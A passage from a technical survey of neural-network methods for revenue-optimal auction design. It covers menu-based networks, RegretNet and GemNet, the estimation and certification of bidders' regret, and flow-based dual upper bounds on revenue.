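- Where the buyer takes both, each point pairs with edge points at which neither value is lower. Utility rises with a slope of 1 in both directions and again reaches the limit.

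This argument also explains the prices, because the weights must balance in each region. If a single item's price is $q$, the region where the buyer takes only the first item has width $1 - q$. Balance requires $3(1-q) = 1$, so $q = 2/3$. The region where the buyer takes nothing must have area 1/3, which fixes the bundle price at 0.862.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that a somewhat more general form of this bound always equals the optimal revenue, so every optimal menu has such a certificate, but it still has to be found. For the triangle, Shen and colleagues described the pairing explicitly in two regions. In the region where the buyer takes both items, they proved only that a suitable pairing exists, which was enough for the proof.

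### An asymmetric menu for two identical items

MenuNet also lets the designer limit the length of the menu, which is useful if buyers dislike long price lists. The optimal menu for two items uniform on $[0,1]$ has four entries, including the empty one. When Shen and colleagues limited the menu to three, the network produced an asymmetric menu even though the two items were interchangeable.

They proved that the best such menu offers the first item for 2/3 or both for 5/6, but not the second item alone. It earns 59/108, or about 0.5463. Such menus earn at most 0.5443 if they treat the two items alike, and selling only the bundle achieves this.

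The duality argument does not handle a limit on the number of entries, so Shen and colleagues proved this result by calculation. They first showed that the bundle can always be one of the entries, and that the other entry needs to include one item with certainty. This leaves only the two prices and the chance of receiving the second item to be found. The best revenue is 59/108 if the bundle price is at most 1, 14/27 (about 0.519) if only the bundle price exceeds 1, and at most 1/2 if both prices exceed 1.

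### One price for items of unequal value

In *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design*, Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka (2025) used RochetNet to find a pattern that holds for any number of items. They trained it on three small problems with a unit-demand buyer: two items uniform on $[0,1]$, two items with different distributions, and three items uniform on $[1,2]$. In all three, the learned menu appeared to charge one price for whichever item the buyer preferred.

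Surprisingly, the optimal menu can charge the same price for either item even when their values have different distributions. In the second problem, the probability that the value is at most $x$ is $\sqrt{x}$ for the first item and $x^2$ for the second, so the second item is worth twice as much on average. If the seller had only one of these items, the best price would be 0.444 for the first and 0.577 for the second. With both on offer, the optimal menu charges 0.606 for either.

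Hashimoto and colleagues proved this for any number of independent items whose distributions have the form $F_j(x) = x^{\alpha_j}$ on $[0,1]$, with any positive exponents. The value of the buyer's favourite item is at most $x$ with probability $x^A$, where $A$ is the sum of the exponents. A seller who charges $p$ for any item therefore earns $p(1 - p^A)$, and the best price is

$$p = (A+1)^{-1/A}.$$

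When the exponents are whole numbers, the result for different distributions follows from the uniform case. If the seller treats three uniform items as one group, the highest of their values has distribution $x^3$. Selling that group alongside a fourth uniform item is the same as selling all four with an extra restriction. If a single price is optimal without the restriction, it is also optimal with it. Other exponents need a separate proof.

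They used computation for the upper bound as well as for the menu. For two uniform items, they solved the dual problem approximately, once with a linear program on a grid and once with neural networks. The plots were simple enough for them to guess the formulas, which they then generalised to any number of items. They checked by hand that the bound equals the revenue of the single price.

A second theorem shows that, for $n$ items with values uniform on $[c, c+1]$, one price is optimal if and only if $c$ is at most a threshold that depends on $n$. The threshold is 1 for two items, about 1.31 for three and about 1.57 for four, and it grows without limit. In the last row of the table, $c$ is 2 and there are two items, so one price is not optimal. The best single price earns about 2.113, while the menu with the coin toss earns 2.133 in expectation. When $c$ is 2, one price becomes optimal once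 there are seven items, because the favourite item's value is then very likely to be close to 3.

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found such a simple mechanism without a computer, but they think deriving it from first principles alone would have been nearly infeasible.

### Why spare entries help

RochetNet searches over menus of 1,000 entries, although none of the five optimal menus has more than four. Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson's experiment on affine maximisers had already suggested that a long list makes a good result more likely. *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* (Hertrich, Tao and Végh, 2023) gives a theoretical reason. It proves that in RochetNet, a path of a few straight pieces connects any two locally optimal menus, and every menu along the path earns almost as much as one of the two ends. It proves the same for a version of affine maximiser auctions.

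The reason is easiest to see for two menus with only a few entries each. Suppose a poor menu has entries $A_1, \dots, A_k$ and a better one has entries $B_1, \dots, B_k$, including the empty entry in each. If the network has room for $k^2$ entries, it can move from the first menu to the second in three stages.

First, it turns the unused entries into copies of the $A_i$ until there are $k$ copies of each. Each changing entry is a mixture of an entry that nobody chose and one of the $A_i$, so it is never better than the buyer's current favourite, and revenue does not change.

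Next, it labels the copies of $A_i$ with the numbers $j = 1, \dots, k$ and moves copy $j$ in a straight line towards $B_j$. After a share $s$ of the journey, this entry is

$$(1-s)A_i + sB_j,$$

and its utility to the buyer is the same mixture of the two utilities. The buyer's favourite is therefore the mixture of its favourite $A_i$ and its favourite $B_j$, and it pays the same mixture of their prices. Total revenue moves in a straight line from that of the poor menu to that of the better one. Finally, the network removes the spare copies of the $B_j$, which again leaves revenue unchanged.

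With enough spare entries, the search can leave a poor menu of this kind without losing revenue at any point. For two menus of four entries, 16 entries are enough. Training may still not find the path, because revenue is flat during the first stage and the gradient gives little indication of which way to go.

### Bundles of many items

The menus so far describe each lottery by one probability per item. These probabilities don't determine a lottery's value when items are worth more together than apart. Suppose a buyer values a pair of shoes at 10 and a single shoe at nothing, and a menu entry offers each shoe with probability 1/2. If one coin toss decides both shoes, the entry is worth 5 to the buyer. With two independent tosses, it is worth 2.5, and if the buyer always gets exactly one shoe, it is worth nothing. A menu could instead list the probability of every bundle, but 50 items have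 about $10^{15}$ bundles.

*BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) avoids such lists by adapting a technique from image generators. It represents a bundle as a point with one coordinate per item, which is 1 if the bundle contains the item and 0 if not. A differential equation moves any starting point through this space, and rounding the final coordinates gives a bundle. Each menu entry needs only a price and a few weighted starting points.

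In training, the program first learns an equation that moves starting points to valid bundles. It then keeps the equation fixed and adjusts the starting points, weights and prices to raise revenue. Revenue has to guide the search because there are no examples of good lotteries to reproduce, whereas an image generator has example images.

The menu keeps its guarantees in the usual way, but choosing the best entry now requires the buyer's exact expected value for every lottery. Wang and colleagues make this value computable by using a finite number of starting points, so the program can add up the values of the possible bundles.

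On single-buyer versions of CATS, a standard collection of simulated auctions of bundles, BundleFlow earned 1.11 to 2.23 times as much as the baselines with 50 to 150 items. The baselines included a single price for everything, menus of fixed bundles, and a version of RochetNet that allocates each item independently. With 50 or 100 items, BundleFlow trained in about 80 percent less time than that version of RochetNet. The later conference version of the paper by Wang and colleagues extends the method to 500 items.

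No optimal menu is known for these auctions, so the experiments show only that BundleFlow beats the alternatives, and some of those were simple.

When Wang and colleagues limited each menu entry to one starting point, so that it offered a definite bundle rather than a lottery, revenue fell by up to 52.7 percent. They conclude that lotteries over bundles are important. Revenue may also have fallen because such menus are harder to train, since a definite bundle can change only in jumps, while the weights in a lottery can change gradually.

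With several bidders, each bidder's menu must depend on the others' bids, and the menus must never allocate the same item to two bidders. GemNet ensures this for additive and unit-demand bidders by adjusting prices on a grid of possible values. That grid would be far too large for bidders with a separate value for every bundle, and Wang and colleagues leave this problem open.

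## Several bidders and several items: penalised violations and exact menus

Any menu gives a valid auction with one buyer, but with two bidders the menus can sell the same item twice. Suppose the seller offers each of two additive bidders the best single-buyer menu for two items uniform on $[0,1]$, which sells either item for 2/3 or both for 0.862. Each bidder takes the first item, alone or in the bundle, with probability 0.602, so both claim it about 36 percent of the time.

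Two neural networks handle this clash in opposite ways. RegretNet, from Dütting and colleagues, never assigns an item to two bidders, but it only discourages lying. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) starts from menus that give bidders no reason to lie, then adjusts the prices until no two bidders choose the same item.

### Why two bidders and two items are hard

If a mechanism resolves competing claims to an item by splitting it between the bidders, each bidder could gain by misreporting. A bidder's report can affect its rival's menu, so a misreport could reduce how much the rival claims.

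Serving one bidder first and offering the other whatever is left is strategyproof, but it reduces revenue. For one item and two bidders with values uniform on $[0,1]$, the best prices are 5/8 for the first bidder and 1/2 for the second, and the seller earns 25/64, or about 0.391. Myerson's auction earns 0.417. It also gives each bidder a menu, with the item priced at the other's bid or 1/2, whichever is higher. The two bidders never both choose the item, because only one can have the higher value.

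Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that every strategyproof auction gives each bidder its favourite entry from a menu that depends only on the others' bids, and that these entries together never contain more than one unit of any item. Conversely, any auction with these properties is strategyproof.

The last property makes the optimum hard to find. A seller with one buyer chooses one convex utility function. With two bidders, she needs such a function for each bidder at every possible bid of the other, and the resulting allocations must be jointly feasible at every pair of bids. For one item, virtual values determine who wins. With several items, the misreports that tempt a bidder depend on the auction itself, so the seller cannot work out virtual values in advance. The only exact solution that Wang and colleagues knew of for several bidders and items is Andrew Yao's from 2017, for two items that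 each bidder values at one of two levels.

### How RegretNet works

RegretNet consists of two networks, which both take all the bids as input. For additive bidders, the allocation network computes a score for each bidder and item, plus a score for leaving each item unsold. A softmax turns the scores for an item into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, if two bidders have scores of 2 and 1 and the score for leaving the item unsold is 0, the first bidder gets the item with probability 0.67, the second gets it with probability 0.24, and it stays unsold with probability 0.09. For unit-demand bidders, the network also normalises a second set of scores across the items for each bidder and uses the smaller of the two results, so that each bidder's probabilities add up to at most 1.

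The payment network assigns each bidder a fraction between 0 and 1, and the bidder pays that fraction of its reported value for what it expects to receive. Suppose a bidder values two items at 0.8 and 0.5 and receives them with probabilities 0.67 and 0.4. Its expected value is 0.736, and with a fraction of 0.7 it pays about 0.52. An honest bidder therefore never expects a loss, however the network is trained. The seller could also apply the fraction only to the items the bidder wins, so that an honest bidder would not make a loss after the draw either.

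This design does not guarantee that bidders do best by reporting their true values, so training has to encourage truthful reports. For every sampled profile and every bidder, the program searches for the most profitable lie by gradient ascent, changing the reported values in the direction that raises the bidder's utility. It takes 25 steps per network update, starting from the best lie it found for that profile in the previous pass through the data. The estimated regret is the utility the bidder gains by telling this lie instead of reporting truthfully.

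Dütting and colleagues combine revenue and regret in an augmented Lagrangian, which the program minimises over the network parameters $w$:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\sum_i p_i^w\big(v^{(\ell)}\big) \;+\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,\widehat{\text{rgt}}_i(w) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \widehat{\text{rgt}}_i(w)\Big)^2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of sampled profiles and $\widehat{\text{rgt}}_i$ is bidder $i$'s average estimated regret. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ sets how heavily regret is penalised. If it were fixed, the program would accept violations whenever they raised revenue by more than the penalty. Instead, after every 100 batches the program adds $\rho$ times the remaining regret to $\lambda_i$, so the multiplier keeps rising until the regret is almost gone. In practice, revenue rises sharply early in training, and the later passes mostly remove regret.

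### Results and the generalisation bound

Dütting and colleagues first tested RegretNet on the five single-buyer problems with known optima that they also used for RochetNet. Estimated regret was below 0.001 on each problem.

| Buyer and values | Optimal revenue | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, both uniform on [0,1] | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| Additive, uniform on [4,16] and [4,7] | 9.781 | 9.734 |
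| Additive, uniform on a triangle | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| Unit-demand, both uniform on [0,1] | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Unit-demand, both uniform on [2,3] | 2.137 | 2.137 |

They then tested RegretNet in three settings with two bidders and two items, taken from Sandholm and Likhodedov's work on affine maximisers. With additive bidders and values uniform on $[0,1]$, RegretNet's revenue was 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best affine maximiser found in that work. In the other two settings, a bidder's value for the pair differs from the sum of the two items' values by a random amount. RegretNet's revenue was 2.871 against 2.765 when the bidders were alike, and 4.270 against 4.209 when one was stronger. Estimated regret was again below 0.001. Training took less than 13 hours even for auctions with five bidders and ten items.

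A generalisation bound limits how far the true average regret can exceed the average on the sample. For a network with $R$ hidden layers of $K$ nodes and $d$ parameters whose absolute values sum to at most $W$, the main term in the bound is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{R\,d\,\log\big(N W \max\{K, nm\}\big)}{N}}.$$

A similar bound holds for revenue. Both bounds show that the errors vanish as the sample grows, but they are too loose to certify a trained network. The single-buyer networks had two hidden layers of 100 nodes and about 21,000 parameters. With 640,000 samples, $\sqrt{Rd/N}$ is about 0.26 before the logarithm and constants are included, while the reported regret is below 0.001. The bound also depends on the exact regret on the sample, which a gradient search can only estimate from below. The regret Dütting and colleagues measured on 10,000 fresh profiles is better evidence, as long as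 the search for lies was thorough.

### Why revenue can exceed the optimum

No strategyproof auction can earn more than the optimum on average, so a network that appears to do so must be violating the truthfulness constraints, unless the difference is sampling noise. Suppose a seller has one item and one buyer, whose value is uniform on $[0,1]$, so the optimum is 0.25. She charges 0.5 if the buyer reports at least 0.5, and charges the reported value if it is between 0.49 and 0.5. If the buyer is honest, she earns $0.25 + 0.01 \cdot 0.495$ on average, or about 0.255. The buyer can gain at most 0.01 by lying. But if he lies whenever it benefits him, he reports 0.49 for any value above 0.49, and average revenue drops to $0.49 \cdot 0.51$, just under 0.25.

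Dütting and colleagues explain the 0.554 in the first row of the table in the same way. That figure alone is weak evidence, because an average over 10,000 valuations has a standard error of about 0.004 here, as large as its excess over the optimum. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) trained a modified RegretNet on the same problem. It appeared to earn 0.593, which is too far above the optimum to be noise, and its average regret was 0.019.

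A network can earn no more than the optimal revenue and still not be truthful, because poor training can hide the effect of violations on revenue. In the second row, RegretNet earned half a percent less than the optimum but had some regret.

Dütting and colleagues argued that tiny regret was unlikely to explain the whole lead over affine maximisers in the multi-bidder settings, because regret had added less than one percent to revenue in the single-buyer case. GemNet's result later supported this argument in the uniform setting, where it earned about the same revenue, 0.878, without any regret. The question remains open in the other two settings, since GemNet does not cover bidders who value a pair of items at more or less than the sum of the items' separate values.

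### What a small average can hide

An average regret of 0.001 could mean that every type can gain 0.001 by lying, or that one type in a hundred can gain 0.1 and the rest nothing. A gradient search may also miss the most profitable lie, in which case the true regret is higher than the estimate.

Curry and colleagues measured how much the search misses by computing the best lie exactly. They built the network from units that output the larger of zero and their input. Once a solver knows which units are on, the network is linear in the bids, so an integer program with an on-off variable for each unit can find the best lie for one bidder at one profile. The softmax doesn't fit into such a program, so they replaced it with a similar piecewise linear function. Fractional payments were also hard to include because they multiply two unknowns. In one version, they dropped these payments and penalised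 participation losses instead. That made the programs much faster for a single buyer, but around 5 percent of profiles then left someone with a small loss.

Gradient search found only about 60 to 80 percent of the true average regret. With two bidders and two items, one network's average regret for the first bidder was 0.014, but the search found only 0.009. Most profiles had little regret, but at a few a bidder could gain about 0.1, where the maximum possible gain is 2. Curry and colleagues' networks had more regret than the original RegretNet, so these figures do not apply directly to RegretNet. The certificates cover only the profiles tested. With two bidders and three items, each certificate took 160 seconds on average.

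The quality of the search matters even more for RegretNet's successors. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares the tests researchers used. For RegretNet, Dütting and colleagues started the search from 1,000 random misreports for each bidder and profile and took 2,000 steps from each. The test for RegretFormer, a network built on attention layers, used a single starting point. The test for ALGnet, which trains the auction against a second network that learns to misreport, used 300 starting points and very small steps.

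You et al. estimate regret by starting gradient ascent from better guesses. For each item, they try 1,000 possible reports while keeping the bidder's other reports truthful. The best of these lies gives a lower bound on regret, and together they serve as starting points for gradient ascent. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the published test gave a regret of 0.00156, but lying about one item alone was worth 0.00217 on average, so the test had missed lies that a simple search could find.

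| Bidders and items | Network | Revenue | Regret, original test | Regret, improved test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | RegretNet | 0.878 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 2 and 2 | ALGnet | 0.880 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| 2 and 2 | RegretFormer | 0.902 | 0.0006 | 0.0217 |
| 3 and 10 | RegretNet | 5.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 3 and 10 | ALGnet | 5.55 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| 3 and 10 | RegretFormer | 6.18 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

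RegretNet's own figures are reliable, but RegretFormer's are not, and its higher revenue in these settings probably comes from violations of strategyproofness. Its revenue of 0.902 for two bidders and two items also exceeds 0.892, an upper limit that Jiang and colleagues have since proved for every strategyproof auction in that setting.

There are several replies to the objection about rare types. Since regret is never negative, an average of 0.001 means that at most 1 percent of profiles can have a regret of 0.1 or more. Regret also measures what a bidder could gain by lying if it knew everyone else's bids, and a real bidder, without that knowledge, will usually gain less. *Statistically Truthful Auctions via Acceptance Rule* (2024) gives a method that can be added to almost any learned auction and that, with high probability, bounds the largest regret at test time. For a single item, Guo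 and colleagues can make RegretNet exactly strategyproof by verifying and repairing a tiny allocation network and replacing the payment network with Myerson's formula.

These replies may satisfy a seller who can tolerate occasional manipulation. But a stronger search can still miss a lie, and An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that networks can overfit to the kinds of lies they were trained on. Methods exist for converting an almost truthful auction, such as a trained RegretNet, into a Bayesian incentive compatible one, but Wang and colleagues knew of none that makes it exactly strategyproof.

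### GemNet's menus

RochetNet handles only one buyer, the class of affine maximisers excludes many truthful auctions, and RegretNet does not guarantee exact truthfulness. GemNet has none of these limits for additive and unit-demand bidders, but it needs a heavy computation after training.

Each bidder has two separate networks, which take only the other bidders' bids as input. One produces a list of lotteries over the items, and the other produces their prices. Together these form a menu, usually with 300 entries, including one that gives the bidder nothing at a price of zero. With a single buyer there are no other bids, and the method reduces to RochetNet.

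Training maximises revenue minus a penalty for over-allocation. For each sampled profile, the program sums each item's award probabilities across the bidders' favourite menu entries and penalises any total above a limit slightly below 1. GemNet's menus are always truthful, and this training makes them nearly feasible, whereas RegretNet guarantees feasibility and is trained towards truthfulness, which it nearly achieves. Wang and colleagues keep only networks whose menus over-allocate an item on at most 0.1 or 0.5 percent of test profiles, depending on the setting.

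### Repairing the prices

The program removes the remaining clashes by changing prices. Suppose bidder 1 values items A and B at 0.5 and 0.9, and its menu offers B for 0.6 or both for 1. It prefers both, which gives it a surplus of 0.4 instead of 0.3 from B alone. If bidder 2 is taking A, the program can raise the price of the pair to slightly more than 1.1, and bidder 1 will choose B.

The new price must not depend on bidder 1's report, so it must be the same for every type of bidder 1 that faces the same rival bid. Some of these types never caused a clash. If bidder 1 had valued A at 0.95, for instance, bidder 2's menu might have priced A so high that bidder 2 did not choose it. The program therefore has to account for all of bidder 1's possible values together.

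It does this on a grid. For each grid value of bidder 2, a mixed integer program looks for price changes $\Delta_k$ to the entries of bidder 1's menu, where entry $k$ has probabilities $\alpha_k$ and price $\beta_k$. It minimises the total size of the changes, subject to one condition for every grid value $v_1$ and every entry $k'$ that would clash with bidder 2's choice:

$$\max_{k\ \text{compatible}} \big(v_1\cdot\alpha_k - \beta_k - \Delta_k\big) \;\ge\; v_1\cdot\alpha_{k'} - \beta_{k'} - \Delta_{k'} + s.$$

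The integer variables select the compatible entry that reaches the maximum. This entry must also beat the other compatible entries by the margin $s$. A solution always exists, because the program can raise the prices of all nonempty entries until bidder 1 prefers the empty one. With two bidders, adjusting one bidder's menu is enough. With more, the program adjusts the bidders' menus in turn, using the menus it has already adjusted.

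### From the grid to all values

Real bids fall between grid points, which broke both guarantees in the rounded linear programs. GemNet handles this with the margin $s$ and a limit on how quickly its networks' outputs can change with their inputs. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving every input by at most $\delta$ changes each output by at most $L\delta$. Let $L_a$ be this constant for the lottery networks and $L_p$ for the price networks, and let neighbouring grid points be $\epsilon$ apart, so every bid is within $\epsilon/2$ of a grid point.

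Take two additive items with values up to 1. Between a grid point and any bid near it, the gap between the utilities of two menu entries can change for three reasons:

- The bidder's own two values move by up to $\epsilon/2$ each, which changes the gap by at most $\epsilon$.
- The prices of the two entries move by up to $L_p\epsilon/2$ each, which changes it by at most $L_p\epsilon$.
- The probabilities in the two entries move by up to $L_a\epsilon/2$ each, which changes it by at most $L_a(2\epsilon + \epsilon^2)$.

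Wang and colleagues set the margin to the sum of these amounts,

$$s = \epsilon + L_p\,\epsilon + L_a\,(2\epsilon + \epsilon^2).$$

An entry that beats the others by $s$ at the grid point is therefore still the best choice everywhere nearby. With more items, the first term may have to be larger because more values can change at once.

The bidders' choices stay the same, but the probabilities in the chosen entries can change. With $n$ bidders, the total probability for an item can rise by at most $n L_a\epsilon/2$. The program keeps the total at least this far below 1 at every grid point, so it does not exceed 1 anywhere.

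The finished auction satisfies all of Hammond's conditions. The networks do not use a bidder's own bid to set its menu, and the price changes depend only on the grid point nearest to the others' bids, so a bidder cannot trigger or avoid them. Each bidder receives its favourite entry, and these choices are always jointly feasible. The auction is therefore exactly strategyproof, and the empty entry makes it individually rational.

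To keep the margins small, Wang and colleagues limit $L_a$ during training, usually to between 0.00001 and 0.0001. At that level, the lotteries on a bidder's menu hardly change with its rivals' bids, so rivals affect the menu almost entirely through its prices. This need not restrict the auction much, since a high enough price has the same effect as removing an entry.

### Running costs

With two bidders, two items and 100 grid values per item, there are 10,000 integer programs. In their basic form, each has about 549,000 integer variables and takes 9,771 seconds on average, so solving them all in sequence would take about three years.

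Most of this work is unnecessary because the trained menus are nearly feasible. The repair skips every grid value of bidder 2 at which nothing clashes, which leaves 3,527 cases. In each, it has the solver keep most of the choices that already fit. If prices may only rise, it can also drop all entries that give the bidder negative utility, typically more than 99 percent of the menu. Finally, it uses a coarser grid where the networks change slowly. A typical program then has 28 integer variables and takes about a second, and the whole repair takes about an hour.

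The number of grid points still grows exponentially. With two bidders and three items, the same grid would have a million values for the rival instead of 10,000.

### Revenue and known optima

In the settings below, all values are uniform on $[0,1]$, and the bidders are additive except in the last row. AMenuNet is the learned affine maximiser. The last column reports RegretNet or RegretFormer, whichever had the higher revenue.

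| Bidders and items | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet or RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 2 and 5 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 |
| 3 and 5 | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 |
| 2 and 10, unit-demand | not applicable | 1.291 | 1.429 | 1.432 |

GemNet earns more than AMenuNet in every row, by between 1 and 3 percent in the first three. The 12 percent difference in the fourth row looks unusually large and would be worth checking.

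Wang and colleagues also report revenue of 0.898 for GemNet with two bidders and two items, but this cannot be right for a strategyproof auction because it exceeds the proven limit of 0.892. Jiang and colleagues use 0.876. They attribute the 0.908 to RegretNet, but it more likely belongs to RegretFormer, since the original RegretNet earned 0.878.

Yao's two-item problem is a useful test because it has several bidders and a known optimum. In one version, two bidders value each item at 3 with probability 0.3 and at 4 otherwise. Two separate Myerson auctions earn 7.40, and the optimal auction earns 7.4774. GemNet earned 7.4735 before the price repair and 7.4774 after it, while AMenuNet earned only 7.07. GemNet's allocation was already right before the repair, which corrected the prices as well as removing clashes.

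GemNet matched the optimal revenue to four decimals in six of the seven versions tested and fell 0.001 short in the other. Some of these versions are easy. If the higher value is 7 instead of 4, for example, the seller maximises revenue by charging 7 for each item, which earns $2 \cdot 0.91 \cdot 7 = 12.74$. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few types, a linear program could also solve these problems.

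For continuous values, GemNet can fall slightly short of a known optimum. In a single-item auction with three bidders and an irregular distribution, it earned 2.346, compared with 2.368 for Myerson's optimal auction. The reported revenue for the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer was 2.531, which is 7 percent more than any strategyproof auction can earn.

### Reading a learned auction

Each GemNet bidder chooses from a menu, so a plot of one bidder's allocation has sharp borders between regions. With two bidders and two items, these regions resemble those of Manelli and Vincent's optimal single-buyer menu, and Wang and colleagues conjecture that the learned auction is close to the unknown optimum. RegretNet's regions are similar but have blurred edges. The plots can also reveal faults that revenue figures would not, such as AMenuNet sometimes giving a bidder an item it values at zero when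 there are three bidders and three items.

Interpreting networks without menus requires other tools. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, examined CITransNet, a regret-penalised network that also reads public descriptions of the bidders and items. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites CITransNet's internal signals as combinations of a few features from a larger dictionary. For two bidders and five items, the dictionary had 512 features, and no more than 32 were active for any bidder-item pair. Replacing the original signals with the rewritten ones barely changed the auction's results.

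Kong and colleagues then switched off, halved or doubled one feature at a time. For 165 features, a chosen outcome, such as revenue or a bidder's utility, moved steadily in the direction they had predicted. Strengthening 26 of these significantly raised regret, and strengthening 17 lowered it. The largest increases were more than ten times the largest decreases, so it seems easier to make this network less truthful than more truthful by adjusting single features. The regret figures again come from a search for profitable lies, and You and colleagues found that earlier tests had moderately underestimated CITransNet's regret.

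In a version with one item, Kong and colleagues compared the features with Myerson's auction. One feature was nearly inactive when the item would go unsold under Myerson's rule and active when it would sell. When one auction of each kind was compared, the feature was stronger in the one with a sale 96 percent of the time. Nobody had shown the network Myerson's rule, so it had learned something like a reserve price from the revenue objective alone. Doubling the feature brought the allocation closer to Myerson's by only about 0.001 on average, and removing it moved the allocation away by about 0.002.

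## Upper bounds on revenue: how near the found auctions come to the optimum

GemNet earns 0.878 when it sells two items to two additive bidders with values uniform on $[0,1]$, but when it appeared, nobody could rule out a strategyproof auction that earned 0.95. In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues published upper bounds on the revenue of any strategyproof auction with two or three bidders.

The bounding method starts from the dual of Conitzer and Sandholm's linear program. Every linear program that maximises a quantity has a dual that minimises another, and any feasible solution of the dual, even if it is not optimal, gives an upper bound on the original maximum.

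### Multipliers as flows

Take one item and one buyer, whose value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. For each type $v$ and each lie $v'$, a truthfulness constraint requires that the honest utility $u(v)$ is at least $u(v \to v')$, the utility from telling the lie. Staying out counts as one more lie, so this covers participation too. Now attach a multiplier $\lambda(v,v') \ge 0$ to each constraint. In a strategyproof mechanism, no lie is profitable, so

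$$\text{revenue} \;\le\; \text{revenue} + \sum_{v,v'} \lambda(v,v')\,\big[u(v) - u(v \to v')\big].$$

On the right-hand side, the payment $p(v)$ appears with the coefficient

$$f(v) + \sum_{v'} \lambda(v',v) - \sum_{v'} \lambda(v,v'),$$

where $f(v)$ is the probability of type $v$. If this coefficient were not zero, an extreme payment could make the right-hand side as large as one liked, and the inequality would limit nothing. The multipliers must therefore behave like a flow. Each type receives $f(v)$ from outside and $\lambda(v',v)$ from every other type, and passes all of it on, either to other types or out of the network through the option of staying out. This condition is flow conservation.

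When it holds, the payments cancel. What remains is the probability of a sale to each type, multiplied by $f(v)$ and by a virtual value:

$$\Phi(v) = v - \frac{1}{f(v)}\sum_{v'} \lambda(v',v)\,(v' - v).$$

No mechanism can make this total larger than by selling exactly when $\Phi(v)$ is positive, so revenue is at most the average of $\max\{0, \Phi(v)\}$. Here are three possible flows for the example:

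| Flow | Virtual values of types 1, 2, 3 | Limit on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Every type passes its flow straight out | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Type 3 passes to type 1, the others straight out | −1, 2, 3 | 5/3 |
| Type 3 to type 2, type 2 to type 1, type 1 out | −1, 1, 3 | 4/3 |

All three limits are valid, and the lowest is attainable because a price of 2 sells two thirds of the time and earns 4/3. The flow for the lowest limit runs only along lies that leave the buyer indifferent. At a price of 2, for example, type 3 pays 2 for the item whether it reports 3 or 2. The virtual values in the row for this limit are those Myerson's theory gives for these types.

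### Several items and several bidders

With one item, the flow runs down a single line of types. With two, a bidder of type $(3,3)$ could pass its flow to $(3,2)$, $(2,3)$ or $(2,2)$, and nobody knows the best route in advance. Strategyproofness must also hold for every combination of rivals' bids, so each bidder $i$ needs a separate flow $\lambda_i^{v_{-i}}$ for each $v_{-i}$. The virtual value of item $j$ to bidder $i$ is then

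$$\Phi_{ij}(v) = v_{ij} - \frac{1}{f(v)}\sum_{v_i'} \lambda_i^{v_{-i}}(v_i', v_i)\,(v_{ij}' - v_{ij}),$$

and the same argument as before gives

$$\text{revenue} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\sum_j \max\big\{0,\ \max_i \Phi_{ij}(v)\big\}\Big].$$

The upper bound counts each item at its highest virtual value, or at zero if all its virtual values are negative. The bound holds even if no strategyproof auction can allocate the items this way. On a grid of types, the bound from the best flow equals the optimal revenue among all auctions, including those that sell lotteries.

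Cai, Devanur and Weinberg developed the flow argument in 2016 for Bayesian incentive compatible auctions with finitely many types. Jiang and colleagues credit the strategyproof version to personal communication with Weinberg, Xue and Ryu. The pairing argument that proves the Manelli-Vincent menu optimal is closely related but applies to a single buyer.

### A network that always conserves flow

With two bidders, two items and 50 levels for each value, each bidder has 2,500 types, and the dual has about 31 billion multipliers. Even a slight violation of flow conservation would invalidate the upper bound. Jiang and colleagues therefore train a neural network to produce directions for the flow instead of the flow itself.

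The network takes the rivals' values as input. For every type of the bidder, it outputs the share of the flow that goes to each other type and the share that leaves. A softmax makes the shares add up to 1, and the program keeps the share that leaves above a small constant $\epsilon$. These shares define an absorbing Markov chain, a random process that moves between states until it reaches one it never leaves. Some flow leaves at every step, so all of it eventually does, and the directions determine the amounts. Let $\nu$ be the vector of inflows from outside and $\Pi$ the matrix of shares. The total flow $\mu$ through each type satisfies

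$$\mu = \nu + \Pi^{\top}\mu, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu = (I - \Pi^{\top})^{-1}\nu.$$

The multiplier from type $u$ to type $w$ is $\mu(u)\,\Pi(u,w)$. These multipliers conserve flow for any setting of the network's parameters, up to rounding error.

In the three-type example, suppose a partly trained network sends 90 percent of the flow from each of types 3 and 2 to the next type down and the rest straight out. The virtual values of types 1, 2 and 3 are then −0.71, 1.1 and 3, and the upper bound on revenue is 1.367 instead of 1.333. Poor training loosens the bound, but the optimal revenue can never exceed it.

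Training samples value profiles and adjusts the network to lower the average in the bound. The final bound averages over every profile on the grid, since an average over a sample would only be an estimate. Training took 5 to 10 hours in the largest case.

### From a grid to continuous values

Rounding every value up to the next grid level overstates revenue. For two bidders and two items with uniformly distributed values, the exact linear program gives a revenue of 1.0212 at ten levels, at least 14 percent more than any strategyproof auction can earn from the unrounded values.

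The claim that rounding values up gives an upper bound on optimal revenue needs a proof, because Hart and Reny showed in 2015 that with several items, optimal revenue can fall when values rise. For uniform values, Jiang and colleagues prove the claim using a step they call lifting, which also tightens the bound.

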